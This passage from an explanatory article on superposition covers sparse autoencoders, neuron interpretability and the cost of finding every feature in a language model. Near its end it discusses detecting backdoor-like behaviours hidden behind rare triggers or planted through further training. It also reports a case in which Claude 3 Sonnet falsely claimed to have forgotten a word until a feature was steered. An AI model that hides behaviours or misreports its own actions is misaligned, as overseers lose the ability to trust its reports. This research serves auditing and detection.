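Raising the threshold above 3/2 helps because inactive features far outnumber active ones and so produce more extreme interference. The two requirements differ because errors tend to occur together. If one active feature has an unusually large dot product with the stored vector, its ANDs with many inactive features can be wrong at once. Such cases greatly raise the average number of errors even when they are very rare. In one simulation, every output was correct in all 4,096 random trials, although the expected number of errors was about 3×10¹⁹.

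The constants in the table apply only in an extreme limit. For a million features with ten active, they give widths from about 280 to 2,200. Li and colleagues' fuller formulas, which keep the log k terms, give about 1,370 to 2,580 for the same case. The choice of criterion and threshold therefore affects the width much less than the table suggests.

Li and colleagues also find that, at n = k⁴, recovering the individual features with thresholds takes 18k ln k dimensions, while reading their pairwise ANDs directly takes 50k ln k. If an adversary can choose which features are active, the ANDs need on the order of k² log n dimensions, similar to what Garg and colleagues found for storage.

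### Does training find these solutions?

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The main evidence on whether it does comes from a sequence of papers on one small network, all co-authored by Stefan Heimersheim. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse inputs, as a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into components. One neuron can compute one ReLU exactly. If the network computes 50 of the ReLUs this way and ignores the rest, its squared error is 1/12, or 0.083, per active feature. The trained network did better, which suggested that it computed more functions than it had neurons. But Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed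 computation" instead.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network placed its 100 inputs along fixed random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a skip connection carried them past the neurons to the output. Because the directions overlapped slightly, each output also received small amounts of the other inputs. The neurons could lower the loss by correcting this mixture. Bhagat and colleagues show that the set-up is equivalent to training the neurons alone on the target

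y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M describes the mixing.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. When they trained a network with mixing and then continued training it on clean targets, its loss immediately returned to that of the simple solution. The advantage also grew with the size of M, up to a point. This is strong evidence that the mixing term caused the advantage, although they could not fully explain the trained weights. A solution they built by hand from M beat the simple one but did not match the trained network.

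Removing the mixing was not enough to produce shared computation. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the skip connection and trained on the clean ReLU target, with two inputs active on average. Under squared error, the network still learned half of the features and ignored the others. When they minimised the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well.

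The fourth power gives more weight to large errors than the square does. Suppose a network can either miss one output by 1 or miss ten outputs by 0.4 each. The total squared error is 1 in the first case and 1.6 in the second, so ignoring one feature is better. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and about 0.26, so spreading the error is better. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried five exponents above 2, from 2.5 to 8, and all of them led to shared solutions.

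In the network trained on fourth powers, each feature activates a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of ten to twelve features. To test whether these sets identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons. The largest output switched to the second feature for every pair they tested. They also replaced the trained weights with a description that uses only the sets and three numbers, which raised the loss by 13%. For comparison, the solution that serves half of the features has a loss 28 times that of the trained network.

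These tests are good evidence that the network computes in superposition, with sparse codes similar to those of Hänni and colleagues. However, two functions per neuron is a modest amount of sharing, and the outputs are systematically too small. Shi and colleagues report that they average about 81% of the correct value.

The choice of loss cannot be the whole explanation either, because the absolute-value network shared neurons under squared error. That network had a bias and a ReLU at its output, which can remove interference, and this one had neither. Adler and Shavit report that, in later work with Dan Alistarh, they found their routing scheme in small networks trained normally on pairwise ANDs. Training can therefore find shared computation in several settings, but how much depends on the architecture, the task and the loss. Language models usually train on cross-entropy, which penalises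 low probabilities for the correct next token, so the squared-error and fourth-power results don't carry over directly.

### Readable features and used features

A network can compute some features without any training. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with random weights and a width of about 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, makes the AND of every pair of inputs readable to within ε. To read the AND of A and B, one adds the activations of the neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign and subtracts those of the others. If only one of the two inputs is on, the two groups have the same average activation and cancel. If both are on, weights of the same sign reinforce each other, so the same-sign group is more active on average after the ReLU.

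This matters for probes, the linear readouts that researchers train on labelled examples to test whether a layer represents some property. A probe might detect "in French and mentions a dog" in a layer even if the layer never learned to compute this combination and no later layer uses it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that the same effect could explain why probes on language models can find arbitrary combinations of concepts, such as whether exactly one of two unrelated statements is true. They advise similar caution about features that sparse autoencoders find.

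To show that a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and observe the effect on later computation, as they did in the small network by swapping activations between features. A count based only on successful probes can include a very large number of combinations that the network never uses.

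## How many features do language models hold, and could all of them be found?

In the toy networks, researchers chose the features and could check which ones the network stored. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers have to infer them from its activations. Their main tool for this, the sparse autoencoder, can't count the features because researchers decide beforehand how many it can find.

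### Dictionaries with millions of entries

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one wide hidden layer, which researchers train on a language model's activations. Let a be one list of m activations. The autoencoder has N entries, together called its dictionary, and each entry has a readout vector uᵢ, a bias cᵢ and a direction vᵢ. It computes how active each entry is,

fᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ·a + cᵢ),

and rebuilds the activations as â = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ plus a constant vector. Training minimises the average of

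|a − â|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ|vᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises total activity so that only a few entries are active on each input. Researchers choose λ to balance the two. Compressed sensing also looks for values with a small total that explain the activations, but the autoencoder has to learn the directions as well, and it computes the values in one step. If training works as intended, entry i corresponds to a feature of the language model and vᵢ to that feature's direction.

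In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. They used activations taken halfway through the model from the residual stream, the vector to which each layer in turn adds its output.

| Entries | Share unused | Entries in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
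| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

"Unused" means the entry was never active in a sample of ten million tokens. An entry for something that comes up once in a hundred million tokens would usually be counted as unused, so the unused entries don't show that the model had run out of features. Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the number of unused entries.

Whether a concept gets a dictionary entry depends largely on how common it is in the training text. Templeton and colleagues tested this on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of an entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of entries in use, or roughly one mention in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. The model could name every London borough and dozens of streets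 in many of them, but only about 60% of the boroughs had an entry. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion entries in use. Templeton and colleagues don't estimate the total number of features, but they think they quite likely fell orders of magnitude short of finding them all, even for this one layer.

Storage limits don't rule out a billion features, at least for the most powerful readouts. By the frequency rule, the r-th most common feature should appear about once in r tokens. If each feature is active only where its concept appears, going from 12 million features to a billion adds only ln(1,000/12), or about 4.4, active features per token. The 12-million dictionary had fewer than 300 active entries on an average token. For n features with k active at once, the compressed-sensing formula k log(n/k), with k = 300 and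 the constant set to one, gives about 3,200 dimensions for 12 million features and 4,500 for a billion. Computing the features is harder than storing them, since the parameter limit in the previous section was about 1.4 million new features for a layer with 4,096 neurons.

### Why the number of entries can mislead

One entry in a small dictionary often becomes several in a larger one. Templeton and colleagues found a single "San Francisco" entry in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven narrower ones in the largest. The larger dictionaries also contained entries with no counterpart in the smallest, such as a group about earthquakes. The added entries are therefore a mix of new features and finer divisions of old ones, and it isn't obvious where the dividing should stop.

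A missing entry doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. Templeton and colleagues point out that an entry for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State together specify New York City. The model may represent some of the missing boroughs through similar combinations.

Much of the activations also remains unexplained. The three dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance, but not necessarily 65% of the features, because common features contribute most of the variance. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the reconstruction from a 2024 autoencoder typically made a model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq adds that a dictionary might miss half of the features, or even 90%, and still raise the loss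 by only a small fraction of a unit.

It is also unclear what should count as one entry in a dictionary. The days of the week can form a ring in two dimensions, which a dictionary might cover with seven entries or some other number. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions whether directions correspond to concepts at all. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a language model towards a different task when added at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they may be rare in ordinary processing, but they show that a vector's direction alone doesn't determine its effect on the network.

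An entry can also look meaningful without matching anything the network learned. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders but barely let their directions move from random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several of the usual tests of whether entries are meaningful. Finding millions of entries with sensible descriptions is therefore weak evidence that the network has millions of features with those particular directions. Templeton and colleagues got stronger evidence for selected entries by changing how active they were. When they strongly activated an entry for errors in code, the model reported an error in a program that had none.

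### Effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, try to make the count less dependent on the size of the dictionary. They add up each entry's activity over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries, which gives each entry a share pᵢ. The number of "effective features" is

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ),

the exponential of the entropy of these shares. Four entries with equal shares give F = 4. If one entry has 97% of the activity and three others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by m gives their measure of superposition.

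In toy models with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, it peaked in the early layers' neurons and then declined. Bereska and colleagues also used it to test whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen input changes, as Elhage and colleagues had found in toy networks. Training image classifiers to resist such changes sometimes raised the number of effective features, mainly when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity. Superposition therefore cannot be the whole cause of the vulnerability.

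Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could encode the features without interference. That can't be right if each feature's value is read out linearly, because four independent features need four perpendicular directions no matter how rare three of them are. F is better understood as a measure of how evenly activity is spread across features, and it gives rare features almost no weight. It can therefore be low even when there are very many features. For 12 million equally strong features whose frequencies fall as 1/r, where r is a feature's frequency rank, F would be only about 44,000.

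### What scaling laws reveal

Larger language models predict text better, with loss falling roughly as a power of model size. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) connect this pattern to superposition. They trained a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model with up to 10,240 features of unequal frequency, and varied its width m. They controlled the amount of superposition by adding a term to the training rule that either shrank the feature vectors or pushed them towards length one.

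With little superposition, the network stored only the most common features, and the loss came from the ones it dropped. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, that loss falls as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the number of dimensions. With strong superposition, the network stored all the features, and the loss came from interference between them. The squared overlap between feature directions is about 1/m when features far outnumber dimensions, and the loss fell as 1/m for many different frequency distributions.

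Liu and colleagues fitted four families of open language models and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. The dropped-feature explanation would predict a much smaller exponent, because word frequencies follow a power law with α near 1. The fit therefore favours strong superposition, but the evidence is indirect because larger models also have more layers and parameters, the toy model has no transformer layers, and other theories produce power laws too.

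The exponent can't be used to estimate the number of features, because it is near 1 whether there are ten features per dimension or a thousand. Liu and colleagues do mention one set of features that can be counted, the tokens. A language model has to represent more than 50,000 different tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is more than 12 tokens per dimension, not counting any more abstract concepts.

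### Do individual neurons already have one job?

Each transformer layer contains a block of neurons that reads from the residual stream and writes back to it. A neuron always writes the same vector, scaled by its activation. Researchers turned to autoencoders because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Templeton and colleagues found that their autoencoder entries were not just copies of neurons. For 82% of the entries they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3.

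In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata works at Goofire, an interpretability company, and had helped discover one of the original examples of a polysemantic neuron, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Each neuron has two "poles", its positive and negative activations. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing.

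That second choice greatly affects a count of features, because a neuron can be easy to understand and still respond to several of them. One of Cammarata's neurons first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". A person checking whether the neuron makes sense would see one job, but an autoencoder could reasonably give it three entries.

Other groups have tested parts of the claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as autoencoder entries do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one function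 or one that was far more important than the others, although some were polysemantic.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons that a model needed fell with size, but the number per token rose, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, it needed 12% of active neurons once the ranking also included those outside the selected experts. These results qualify the claim of sparsity. They do not test the 90% figure, for which inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study.

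A neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated inputs may still output a single concept. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John, and it adds "John" in both cases. Across their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. This is evidence against the kind of sharing in the absolute-value network, where one neuron wrote to the outputs of two features.

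### Clean neurons and a crowded stream

Even if every neuron represented a single concept, the residual stream would still have superposition. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, but its stream has only 5,376 dimensions. If every neuron wrote a different concept, the stream would have to hold about 250 directions per dimension. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs it more and superposition in both would create too much interference. Linsefors also doubts that error correction of the kind Hänni and colleagues proposed would be worthwhile.

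However, many of these neurons must write related or overlapping content rather than separate, readable features. If the largest Gemma 3 model really needs 286,000 neurons on a token, that is 53 for every dimension of the residual stream, and no readout could recover that many independent values. Shone and Dunlap's results on facts are consistent with this overlap. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to that fact. Counting neurons would therefore be no more reliable than counting dictionary entries as a way to estimate the number of features.

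The crowded stream also makes it hard to tell which features affect which. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that even a perfect list of features would not solve this. Features write to the stream and read from it along overlapping directions, so the weights can show a strong connection between two features that never interact on real text. Researchers would need to separate these accidental connections from the ones the model uses.

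### What a complete list would cost

Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of features would let researchers rule out dangerous behaviour by checking that no feature produces it. The computing power needed to train an autoencoder is roughly proportional to its number of entries multiplied by the amount of training data. If each feature has to appear a certain number of times before the autoencoder learns it, the data must grow in proportion to the number of entries, so the computing power grows with the square of that number. Going from 12 million entries in use to a billion would then take about 7,000 times as much computing power for a single layer. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features in all layers with their method would take much more computing power than training the model had, which they considered untenable without far more efficient algorithms.

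Dictionaries tend to find common features before rare ones, which is also bad for safety. If a hidden behaviour depends on a trigger that appears once in a billion tokens, its feature would be among the last to be found. Researchers could train the dictionary on text in which the trigger is common, but only if they already suspected what it was.

A complete list of features would not by itself show whether a model is harmful, because a harmless model can also have features for harmful things. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, and were not surprised, since the training text is full of such subjects. They consider it more informative to study when these features become active. To rule out a behaviour, researchers would therefore have to know every situation that activates the relevant features, and what the model does with them.

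A partial list of features is enough for more modest aims. Templeton and colleagues told Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although its architecture makes this impossible. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When they set this feature to twice its usual maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it.

Neurons are useful in a similar way and need no extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they output. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in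 models through further training.
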